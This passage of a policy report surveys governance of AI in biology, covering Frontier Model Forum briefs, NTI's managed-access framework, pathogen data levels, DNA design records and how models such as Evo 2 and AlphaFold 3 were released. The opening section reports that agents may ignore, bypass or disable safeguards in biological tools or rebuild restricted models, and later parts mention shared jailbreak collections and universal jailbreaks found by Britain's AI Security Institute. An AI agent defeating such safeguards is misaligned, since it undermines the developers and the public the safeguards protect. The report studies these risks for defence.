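The Frontier Model Forum's most recent brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026), considers the use of biological tools by agents, which are language models that plan a task, use software and carry out many steps with little supervision. Someone who wants to use a protein-design model normally has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the results. An agent can do much of this, which gives the person access to existing abilities without any advance in biology.

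Agents could also undo precautions taken by developers of biological models. The Forum warns that agents may help users restore knowledge that a developer filtered out, or rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. It cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

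The Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, since each may look harmless on its own. Monitoring would have to cover the agent's code, data access and tool use, because the purpose may not be clear from any single message. For higher-risk work, developers could require extra authorisation and human review. The Forum sets no thresholds for these measures, and much of the brief lists research still to be done.

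### What members have adopted

Members' safety frameworks closely match parts of the briefs. All six frameworks contained a version of the non-expert threshold when the Forum described it. According to the July 2025 brief, all six also included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Data filtering, abuse monitoring over time, staged release and blocking users in sanctioned countries appeared in only some frameworks.

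This agreement is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, because the Forum compiled the threshold from documents its members had already published, and none of them had to change anything to comply. Companies were also using all three test methods before the Forum classified them. The companies may have influenced one another in the Forum's earlier meetings, but the annual report names no framework that changed because of a brief.

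There is even less evidence of adoption for the other two briefs. The Forum presents the reporting tiers as its members' preliminary thinking and names no framework that contains them. The brief on agents is too recent to have been widely adopted. Two weeks before it appeared, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had already called better tests for agents a priority.

The practice of vetting users before giving them advanced capabilities has clearly spread since the briefs came out. In July 2025 the Forum still classed checks on users' identities as experimental. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had vetting programmes, The Irish Times reported. Cybersecurity probably drove this more than the Forum's brief did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had seen the problem arise first in cybersecurity and would need similar programmes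 for the sciences.

### Shared tests and confidential warnings

The Forum has a more visible effect on testing through the AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million from its four founding members and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, for work on biological and other severe risks.

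One grant helped SecureBio, a non-profit research group, build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with photographs from real experiments, test whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the frontier laboratories, including the non-member xAI, have cited its tests in their safety documents. This is better evidence of influence than the briefs offer, because companies used something the fund helped create. But SecureBio's claim covers all its tests and doesn't single out the Virology Capabilities Test, and a citation does not show that a result changed a decision.

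Members also exchange warnings under a voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Company lawyers helped define the agreement, which covers flaws in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that finds a way around its own safeguards can warn its rivals, whose models may have the same weakness.

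The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use biological questions. The Forum had not published this material, though it hoped to say more later in the year. The update does not give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that a company had fixed because of one.

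Competition law complicates these exchanges, since rivals could also use the shared information to coordinate commercially. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The Forum plans to open the exchange to non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies rather than universities that build biological models.

### NTI's AIxBio Global Forum

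NTI first convened the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024 to reach people whom company consortia leave out. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, the forum has more than 25 members. Those who wished to be named include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and several African research and policy organisations. None of the named members comes from a company that mainly builds biological AI models.

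NTI, which leads the forum, described its plans in the white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*. It wanted the forum to become an independent organisation with its own staff within two to three years. Funding might come from philanthropies or governments, but the paper names no specific funder. NTI compared seven existing bodies and chose to model the forum on independent organisations such as the World Economic Forum in the short term. A United Nations agency would carry more authority with governments, but NTI thought that countries were unlikely to agree on one soon. It also noted that the UN's civil aviation agency takes about two years to write a standard, which is too slow for AI.

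The forum works through discussion, recommendations and two standing technical groups, and it cannot compel its members. One group covers biological design tools, and the other scans for new risks and ways to test for them. The forum has published surveys of new developments, and NTI has separately written a framework for managed access to biological models.

The forum's best-known product is NTI's 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which now has 43 signatories. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, and the geneticist George Church, who had also signed the protein designers' commitments. The signatories expect AI to make attacks easier to carry out and to increase the harm they could do. They write that without better safeguards, skilled attackers might be able within a few years to design pathogens worse than those in nature. They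 also expect AI to weaken existing defences, such as DNA screening and disease surveillance.

The statement is useful as a sign of concern across countries and professions, but it is a weaker tool than the 2024 commitments for changing what developers do. The signatories call on governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards together, without promising anything about their own models. They signed as individuals, as the protein designers did.

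The forum took on a more technical task in August 2026, when NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a working group with technical input from SecureBio. The group brings together people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test models' biological capabilities. NTI says the group will publish shared terms and voluntary conventions for reporting results.

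The group starts from the problem that two laboratories can test the same model and get results that seem to conflict, perhaps because one gave the model tools or more time to reason. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group's founding document, gives the example of the reasoning-effort setting, which can change a score but which testers do not always report. Readers who don't know the setting may attribute a difference in scores to the models rather than to how they were tested.

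Even comparable results may measure different things. A model's refusal of dangerous requests is evidence about its safeguards, not its knowledge. A model that scores high on a knowledge test may add little risk if an attacker still lacks materials and laboratory skill. An uplift study measures what its participants gained under its conditions, so a company needs further evidence before applying the result to other people. The group plans to set out what evidence a company needs before using each kind of result to make decisions about release or safeguards.

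Its first planned products are a research agenda, a new classification of tests that builds on the Frontier Model Forum's, and a template for reports. Participants will also say what they would decide given the same hypothetical or published result. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, assumed a different attacker or applied a different threshold. That could expose uncertainty hidden by the word "significant" in the companies' frameworks. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's classification, the work will also cover biological AI models.

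Participants in the group may discuss only information that is already public. Attendance is by invitation, NTI does not publish the membership list, and nobody may reveal who said what. The group will not audit companies, certify tests or make release decisions. These rules make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they also stop participants from comparing the unpublished tests that companies use to make many of their decisions.

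### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's lab uses company resources for defence against outbreaks. The government's announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in contributions from two companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will contribute its models and expertise.

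The companies are contributing mostly services, so the lab cannot spend the headline sum as it likes. A model credit is worth its stated price to the lab only if the lab would otherwise have paid for that model, and the credit may cost the company less than that to supply. But trusted access could still be valuable because it lets researchers use capabilities that companies withhold from the public.

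The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, though the government has yet to announce the committee's details. The lab is meant to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. The announcement does not give the lab power to inspect a company's models or delay a release, as a regulator might.

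Companies and government have close links. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford welcoming the plan on Anthropic's behalf. Clifford leads international affairs at the company and previously served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Such experience can help a public project work well, but it is also a reason for the lab to publish how it chooses its suppliers and research priorities.

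### A consortium for the wrong models?

There appears to be no consortium made up mainly of companies that build biological AI models. Profluent, Cradle, Basecamp Research and Isomorphic Labs have no public equivalent of the Frontier Model Forum, though some of their people have signed pledges and the companies take part in other organisations' projects. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) sets out a joint policy with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic Labs has also created a unit to deploy its drug-design system quickly in an outbreak, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*.

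Organisations in this field form consortia when they need shared data. The UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* announces up to £8 million for one at Diamond Light Source, a national research facility, to produce data for training drug-discovery models. Companies have been slower to organise shared safety work, perhaps because its benefits go largely to everyone else, while better data benefits consortium members directly.

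Universities and research institutes publish most biological AI models, but they are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members fully agree only on a threshold for how much a model helps people with little expertise, although some members' frameworks also cover experts. Biological models matter more for what they let experts do.

The safeguards that all six Forum members share, refusal training and monitoring, are poorly suited to a protein model whose weights are public. Data filtering and managed access are more practical for a university laboratory, but Forum members had not agreed on data filtering, and they still regarded identity checks for access as experimental in 2025.

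Some Forum members work on biological AI themselves. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, and Microsoft researchers work on protein design. Agents also give members more influence over biological models they did not build. If a scientist asks Claude or GPT to run a university's protein-design model, Anthropic or OpenAI can monitor the agent and stop it. They cannot do this if the scientist runs the biological model directly or connects it to an open-weight language model. The Forum acknowledges that frontier developers "are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools".

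### Should companies lead?

Companies have access to their models that nobody else has. They can test a model before release and before they add safeguards, which shows what an attacker might get from it if the safeguards failed. They also see how people use the model after release, so they can look for patterns that an outside scientist would not notice, such as a user spreading a dangerous project over hundreds of harmless-looking requests.

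The companies also have money and technical staff for work that is expensive in biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability typically requires slow and costly laboratory experiments, whereas testers can measure hacking skill on a computer. The Frontier Model Forum has supported one such laboratory study. But the companies' expertise is mainly in language models, and they too hire specialists such as SecureBio to test for biological risk.

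Speed is another advantage. The Frontier Model Forum published its first four biology briefs in just over seven months, and members can change their own models without waiting for a law. An international standard that takes two years is not quite comparable, because it produces rules that countries have agreed to follow. Still, an early, imperfect brief can help when capabilities change every few months.

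Companies' self-interest is an argument against letting them lead. A company that helps write a rule has reason to choose one it already meets, and the Forum's method makes this likely. When the Forum looks for what all members' frameworks have in common, the result on any point cannot be stricter than the most permissive member's framework. A vague term such as "significant" then leaves each company to judge whether its own product has crossed the threshold, when delay could mean losing customers.

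Companies have also supported rules that would bind them. Google DeepMind backs a federal safety framework for frontier AI, according to AI News. It also supports mandatory screening of synthetic DNA, as did the heads of three AI companies in the June 2026 open letter. Support for screening is weaker evidence of self-restraint, because DNA manufacturers would do most of the work. The safety framework would apply to Google DeepMind itself, although the framework's value would depend on how strict the final law was.

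The lack of sanctions matters because companies' safeguards vary widely in strength. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found at least one jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests for every system it tested, though some systems were much harder to break than others. The institute attributed the difference mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. Two companies can therefore both list "monitoring" in their frameworks but offer very different protection, and nothing in the Forum's published rules would make the weaker one improve.

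An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, objects that the full information-sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Its writer also sees an advantage in privacy, since a company may share with rivals sensitive safety research that it would never publish. The Forum could publish the agreement's rules, how many warnings members exchanged and how often they acted on them, while keeping the warnings themselves secret.

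Private exchange among companies also leaves governments to improvise. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June 2026 after a dispute over a jailbreak. The Forum's exchange had been running for more than a year by then. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of shared facts and standard procedures, and proposes a permanent centre where government and industry would assess threats together. The dispute concerned hacking, but she expects biology to raise harder cases.

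Independent enforcement would address more of the objections. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would have licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards, using outcomes set by the government as the standard. Companies would still supply the models and much of the expertise, but would no longer judge their own compliance. RAND (2026) argues more broadly for shared systems. It found current safeguards fragmented and proposed nine layers of defence. Some of these depend on warning signs that no single company, agency or country could gather, and several would be ineffective if the United States acted alone.

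The auditing proposal, however, is for frontier models. It would not cover a university that publishes the weights of a protein-design model, and such a university is also outside the Frontier Model Forum. The model's developers would still have to assess it themselves, with whatever guidance they could find.

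## Guidance on assessing risk and releasing models

Until recently, a university laboratory that wanted to release a biological AI model responsibly had little guidance on which risks mattered or how to address them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) proposed measures in six areas, including risk assessment and access management. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) called for a written framework on managed access. In January 2026, NTI published this as voluntary guidance for developers in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which drew on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop.

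### Placing a model in a risk level

Carter and Butchello want developers to consider risk before they train a model, while they can still change the training data or set aside money for a hosted service. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with a full assessment of who might misuse the model, what other resources those people would have, and where attempts to make biological weapons tend to stall. Many developers have no access to such experts, so the framework also offers a shorter alternative.

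The developer first finds the model's type in a list of eight, which runs from protein engineering to software that automates experiments. Each type comes with a few ways someone could misuse it, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The developer then judges how far the model could help with any of them. Three other factors can raise the level:

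- The developer trained or validated the model with new experimental data, which may give it abilities that models built on public data lack.
- The model can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them.
- The model works across a wide range of organisms.

The result is one of four levels, each with its own rules on access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
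|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
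| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

The framework has no points system or cut-offs. A model with one of the three factors "may warrant" a higher level, so two careful teams could assign the same model different levels. Carter and Butchello call the levels a starting point and report no test of whether developers apply them consistently.

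### Matching access to the level

A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code lets other scientists see how the model works, but it is of limited use without training. Anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so withholding only the weights restricts access only when training is very expensive. Releasing the weights gives users the model's full abilities without any training.

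Users of a hosted model send requests to servers run by the developer or another organisation and receive results without holding the weights. The framework relaxes the user requirements by one level for hosted models because the host can keep safeguards in place and watch for unusual use. Even counting an account's requests can reveal odd behaviour. A host could also flag requests involving high-risk pathogens, then contact the user or refuse to answer. Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped.

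Licences set out what users may do with a model after downloading it. An ordinary open-source licence is enough at level 1. At level 2, users may pass the model on only to other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on at all. For the top two levels, Carter and Butchello suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or letting them work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads.

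### Checking who the users are

The checks get stricter as the risk rises. To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, a host can automatically check an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. Either an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of the person's affiliation would be enough to show that link.

Users who need a reason for access face closer checks. The host might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, then look for publications, conference talks or an employer that does relevant work. It can also require training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists. Oddly, none of the listed checks involves asking users directly for their reason. For a specific project, the host would look at grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

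Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that sell synthetic DNA. When a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin, those companies often also require a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. The checks on model users are lighter because a model supplies only a digital design.

Many developers could not run such checks alone, so the framework also includes recommendations for funders and hosting services. Funders should provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for shared platforms, standard licences and better ways to assess risk. Hosting services should apply published criteria consistently and make models easy to find, compare and use. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model.

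### An invented model, from first assessment to release

Suppose the university laboratory with the model that designs proteins to bind any target follows the framework. Before training, the team looks up its type of model under protein engineering, where the listed misuses include making toxins more harmful. The model will be general and produce new designs, but the team plans to use only public data and has not tested any designs. The team provisionally chooses level 2 and budgets for a registration page.

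The team then makes 400 of the designs in the laboratory, finds that a third of them bind their targets, and trains an improved version of the model on the results. All three risk factors now apply. A biosecurity specialist from another university thinks the model could give a skilled protein chemist some help with a toxin, though much laboratory work would remain. The team moves the model to level 3.

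The laboratory publishes the code and offers the weights to legitimate researchers who need them, including journal reviewers, if they sign an agreement not to share them. It has nobody to run a permanent web service, so a platform paid for by its funder hosts the model for other identifiable scientists.

An immunologist at a drug company gets access to the hosted version with a company email address. A researcher at a new institute in Ghana wants the weights to adapt the model to local snake venoms, but has no institutional email address and few publications. After a video call and a look at the institute's website, the laboratory agrees to share them. Some months later, the host notices that one account is sending thousands of requests a night and suspends it until the user explains why.

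The laboratory's own experiments helped move its model up from level 2. Without them, the team might have kept it there and let anyone use the hosted version. The protein designers' 2024 commitments create a similar incentive to test less, though it is probably weaker for them because scientists need laboratory results to convince journals and users that a design model works.

### Is managed access premature?

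In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, published four months before NTI's framework, Rivera (2025) advised against managed access for current biological models. The paper came from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation. Rivera argues that security experts have not yet defined the threats clearly enough to decide which models need protection, who should vet users and which users should get access. Rivera also argues that restrictions would obstruct scientists who want to fine-tune a model or combine it with other software.

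Rivera would have US agencies and outside experts first agree on which capabilities are dangerous and develop tests for them. A model that crossed a threshold on those tests would need further review. For federally funded projects likely to produce such a model, review would begin before the grant is awarded. Like Curtis and colleagues, Rivera rejects thresholds based on computing power. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train, just above the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, took less than a four-hundredth of the threshold amount.

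The two positions are closer than they look. Rivera took part in NTI's project, expects models that deserve managed access to appear in the near to medium term, and wants the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to be ready to host them. Carter and Butchello would leave level 1 models completely open and expect relatively few models at levels 3 and 4. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about level 2, which includes broad protein and genome models. NTI's framework would require registration before anyone downloads these models' weights, but Rivera would not require it yet.

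Neither side has measured how much misuse registration would prevent or how much research it would discourage. An affiliation check is quick for most scientists, but a malicious person with a university post could also pass it easily. The better argument for acting early is that nobody can recall published weights if later tests show that a model is dangerous. That argument is strong for a model trained on new pathogen data, but rather weak for a protein model similar to many existing ones.

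### Controlling pathogen data

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological models as a condensed form of their training data. If so, controlling the data may be more effective than controlling the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. These are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name.

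| Level | New data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access and logs of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity and hardware security keys |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
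| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, for viruses that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening and closer monitoring, in a secure research environment |

A secure research environment lets approved scientists run code and train models where the data is held, but they can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from exporting the raw weights of models they had trained. A laboratory could still publish findings from such a model but could not release the model openly.

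They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Delays are a concern because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which US policy on dual-use research has largely left to voluntary commitments.

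The levels are based on the assumption that models learn dangerous abilities mainly from data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive using sequences alone. If larger models can do this generally, the boundaries between levels will need to move. The proposal also doesn't restrict existing data, so a developer could still train on the many viral genomes already in public databases.

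The restrictions also pose a problem during outbreaks, when scientists need data on a dangerous virus quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help only if someone had the authority to lift them within days, perhaps before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

### Attaching a signed design record to a DNA order

When screening software cannot place an unusual design, the DNA maker must contact the customer or make a judgement with little to go on. NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), written with the software company Lattice Automation, would give the maker a record of how the customer arrived at the design. The system would work as follows:

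1. The design software logs each change to the sequence, along with the time, the user and the tool.
2. When the user exports the design, the software calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the record.
3. The software signs the record with a secret digital key, so that the DNA maker can detect tampering.
4. The DNA maker verifies the signature, calculates the checksum again and rejects the record if the two checksums differ.
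5. If they match, the maker can step back through earlier versions of the design and see whether its history fits the customer's explanation.

The record is sent separately from the design, so DNA makers can keep their existing ordering systems and ask for a record only when they need one. The record need not contain the sequence, which helps companies protect trade secrets. A clear history might also get an honest customer's unusual order approved faster.

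The system works only if software companies agree on many small details. If one program saved a sequence in capital letters and another in lower case, the checksums would differ even though the DNA was identical. The proposal also assumes that nobody has tampered with the design software. That is a large assumption for open models, because a user who controls the software can switch off the recording, and a missing record would prove nothing while records remain optional.

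NTI and Lattice Automation have published working code and 11 criteria for judging the system, including an exercise in which testers try to defeat it. They planned to evaluate it with DNA makers and developers of design software, but the proposal includes no results. For now, the system is a plausible engineering idea whose value in screening is unknown.

The proposals act at different points between collecting data and making a molecule, so each misses different things.

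| Proposal | What it controls | Who would apply it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Data Levels | New pathogen data | Data holders, under a public board | Models trained on data that are already public |
| NTI's access framework | The model and its users | Developers and hosting services | Copies of models already released openly |
| EBRC paper | Models above a capability threshold, and DNA orders | Government agencies and DNA makers | Models released before agreed tests exist |
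| Design records | The DNA order | Design software and DNA makers | Designs made with software that keeps no record |

The hypothetical protein-design model would fall outside the Biosecurity Data Levels because the laboratory used no viral data beyond what was already public. NTI's framework would limit who could use the model. If an approved user designed something harmful, a design record might give the DNA maker a reason to stop the order.

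### Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3

Developers released three of the best-known biological models before any of these four proposals appeared. The developers combined data exclusion, expert advice and hosted access in different ways, and one made its model fully open.

The developers of Evo 2 relied on data exclusion and then published the weights. Their team had biosecurity expertise, as Jassi Pannu, who helped devise the Biosecurity Data Levels, co-wrote the Evo 2 paper. Evo 2 closely resembles NTI's example of a level 2 model. Under the framework, its developers would have asked users to register before downloading the weights. The later laboratory success with phage genomes would be a reason to consider a higher level.

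EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through a hosted service and published a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. For the open version, the company filtered the training data and removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins, as Rivera reports. Of the three releases, this one comes closest to NTI's idea of keeping stronger capabilities on a server while giving scientists a model to download.

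After consulting outside specialists, Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, where users could make up to ten submissions a day and choose from a fixed set of small molecules. In an open letter to *Nature*, scientists objected that even the journal's reviewers had not seen the code, according to Rivera. They also feared that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model, as some had done with its predecessor. Since November 2024, researchers with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation have been able to download the weights, while anyone can still use the server.

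Judging by NTI's examples, AlphaFold 3 is probably the least worrying of the three. It predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, which is close to the framework's description of a level 1 model. Yet its weights are harder to get than Evo 2's, so restricted access alone is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is.

Data exclusion noticeably weakened both ESM3 and Evo 2 on virus-related tests. Rivera reports little loss of general performance in ESM3-open or in the first Evo model. But vaccine researchers lose the same abilities as an attacker would, and each developer decides alone which data are too hazardous to include. Others can also undo data exclusion once a model's weights are open. Rivera therefore regards it as a supporting measure, effective only when the developer also controls access to the weights.

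### Cost, unequal access and reproducibility

Managed access costs money for as long as people use the model. Rivera points out that an academic group would have to build a hosted service, pay for servers and maintain the software, usually without extra funds or staff. The small organisations in NTI's case studies also mentioned legal fees for licences. Staff at US national laboratories, by contrast, said they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures they needed.

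Carter and Butchello accept that even a simple registration system could be hard to maintain at an institution with high staff turnover. They propose shared platforms paid for by funders. These would solve much of the problem, but they don't exist. When NTI launched the framework, it promised only to explore building one with technical partners.

Academic promotion criteria are another obstacle to managed release, one that money would not remove. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees explains that they took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and that most would still give little credit for a managed release. Carter and Butchello say that funders and governments should create incentives, but they do not address promotion. A young scientist who follows the framework could therefore receive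 less credit than a colleague who puts the model weights online.

Checks on legitimacy can also favour scientists at rich, established institutions. Someone doing legitimate work at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have no institutional email address or publication list. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and their interviewees suggested human review of applications and free or cheap access. They also argue that hosted models can reach more people than open weights, since many scientists lack the computers or programming skills to run a large model themselves.

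This is a good reply for scientists who want to use a model as it is, but it helps less if they want to modify the model or do not trust the host. Rivera prefers US national laboratories as hosts, but Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some foreign scientists would have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. One added that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An international host might earn more trust, though it would have to deal with several countries' export controls.

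The third objection is that scientists cannot properly check a result without the model that produced it. Carter and Butchello would count peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, including to the full model when necessary. Some hosted services also let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. These measures could satisfy a journal's reviewers, but later readers would depend on the host to keep the same version running and to approve their requests.

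Journals would have to change their rules as well. Many require authors to share data and software openly, and several organisations in the case studies had to negotiate exceptions. One national laboratory found very few journals that would publish results from a restricted model of how epidemics spread. Until more journals accept managed access, it could leave developers with fewer publications as well as higher costs.

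### The proposal for government guidelines

In 2024, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* that nobody yet understood the risks of biological models well enough to design regulation for them. They recommended that the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily, while officials looked into other ways to encourage compliance. They also called for regular reviews of the risks and research into technical safeguards.

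The department does not appear to have published the guidelines for developers of biological models or sought developers' commitment to them, though, as Rivera notes, it has issued guidance for makers of synthetic DNA. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that Britain had so far done no more than issue guidance to firms, in 2024, on reducing the risk of misuse.

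There has been more progress on the think tank's other requests, though the proposal may not have caused it. The centre and RAND Europe produced their own index of risks in 2025, which NTI then used in its framework. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied biological models directly. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could weaken managed access by recreating partly published models. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million national initiative, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, but the lab's announced first priorities do not include guidelines for developers.

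Government guidelines would also have been voluntary, at least at first. But a public research funder could more easily have required its grant recipients to follow them than to follow a framework from a private American organisation. Such a requirement would reach the university laboratories that company consortia leave out.

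## Teaching materials, surveys and training studies

Several groups have produced material that could help developers learn about and apply guidance on releasing models, including sample statements, recorded talks, advice for student teams and a research workshop. None of these groups appears to have measured what people learned or did differently afterwards. Most of the evidence on whether such teaching works comes from neighbouring fields, such as research ethics and software engineering.

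### Resources for developers and students

The Biosecurity Statements Repository (2025) is the most practical of these resources for someone with a model to release. It collects 10 to 20 examples of what developers of biological AI tools have published about misuse. One tab classifies each tool by type, access and the precautions its developers took, and another gives the exact wording of their statements. The two people who compiled it wanted to help developers who know their work carries dual-use risks but are unsure how to discuss them. They hope others will borrow the wording.

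A laboratory could use the repository to see how others explained a decision to filter training data, and might think of a question it had missed. But copying the wording is much easier than doing the work it describes. The compilers count merely acknowledging dual-use risk as a "biosecurity action", alongside consulting experts and testing the model. Entries can also be outdated or incomplete. The compilers' own example, from July 2025, describes AlphaFold 3 as hosted on a secure server with a login, but omits that academic researchers could by then download the weights.

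The *Biodesign in Focus* recordings come from talks held the evening before the 2025 workshop on the protein designers' commitments. According to Rosetta Commons, the organisers intended the talks to educate policy professionals. Speakers covered the history of protein design, the use of AI to develop vaccines, and DL4Proteins, a set of free interactive notebooks that teach AI methods for designing proteins. The recordings can therefore help officials understand the models, but they offer developers little help with assessing them.

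The notebooks reach a more useful audience, because university courses already use them as core teaching material. Michael Chungyoun, the doctoral student who presented them, described them as a way to work around scarce computing power and difficult technical papers. An exercise on risk assessment would fit well in such a course, because students would learn about the subject while learning to build the models.

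iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, also reaches people early in their careers. In iGEM's *Responsible Design*, teams find questions to consider while planning a project, such as who would use the product, who might be harmed and whether others could misuse it. They record the risks and their precautions in a Safety and Security Form, which they update as the project changes. iGEM also gives commendations for good work. A team from Bielefeld won one in 2018 for considering how its method of recovering metals from discarded electronics could damage electronics still in use.

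A student team that trained an AI model could use the same form, though this guidance is not specific to AI models. Researchers could also look for evidence of learning by comparing early and final versions of the forms to see whether teams had changed their designs or only described the risks at greater length.

Machine-learning researchers had their own event, the *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), at one of the largest AI conferences. The programme for 6 December 2025 in San Diego listed six talks and 32 posters. Judging by their titles, about 15 of these 38 papers dealt directly with models of proteins, genomes, molecules or cells, and most of the rest with language models. Topics included attacks on the safeguards of DNA models, ways to erase dangerous concepts from a design model, and the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues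 proposed. Specialists can learn from such papers how safeguards fail, which they cannot learn from general principles. The number of papers measures interest in the subject, but not whether attendees later tested their own models.

Some organisations want training to become a condition of funding. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) grew out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, and its endorsers include biosecurity centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins. It proposes that governments encourage investors to train AI start-ups in biosecurity when they fund them. Start-ups might treat the training as a formality, so investors would need to know which kinds have any effect. The National Academies have advised designers of courses on dual-use research to plan early how they will evaluate the courses. They also warned that such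 courses compete for space in crowded curricula and that students face pressure to focus on their research.

### What protein designers told Rosetta Commons

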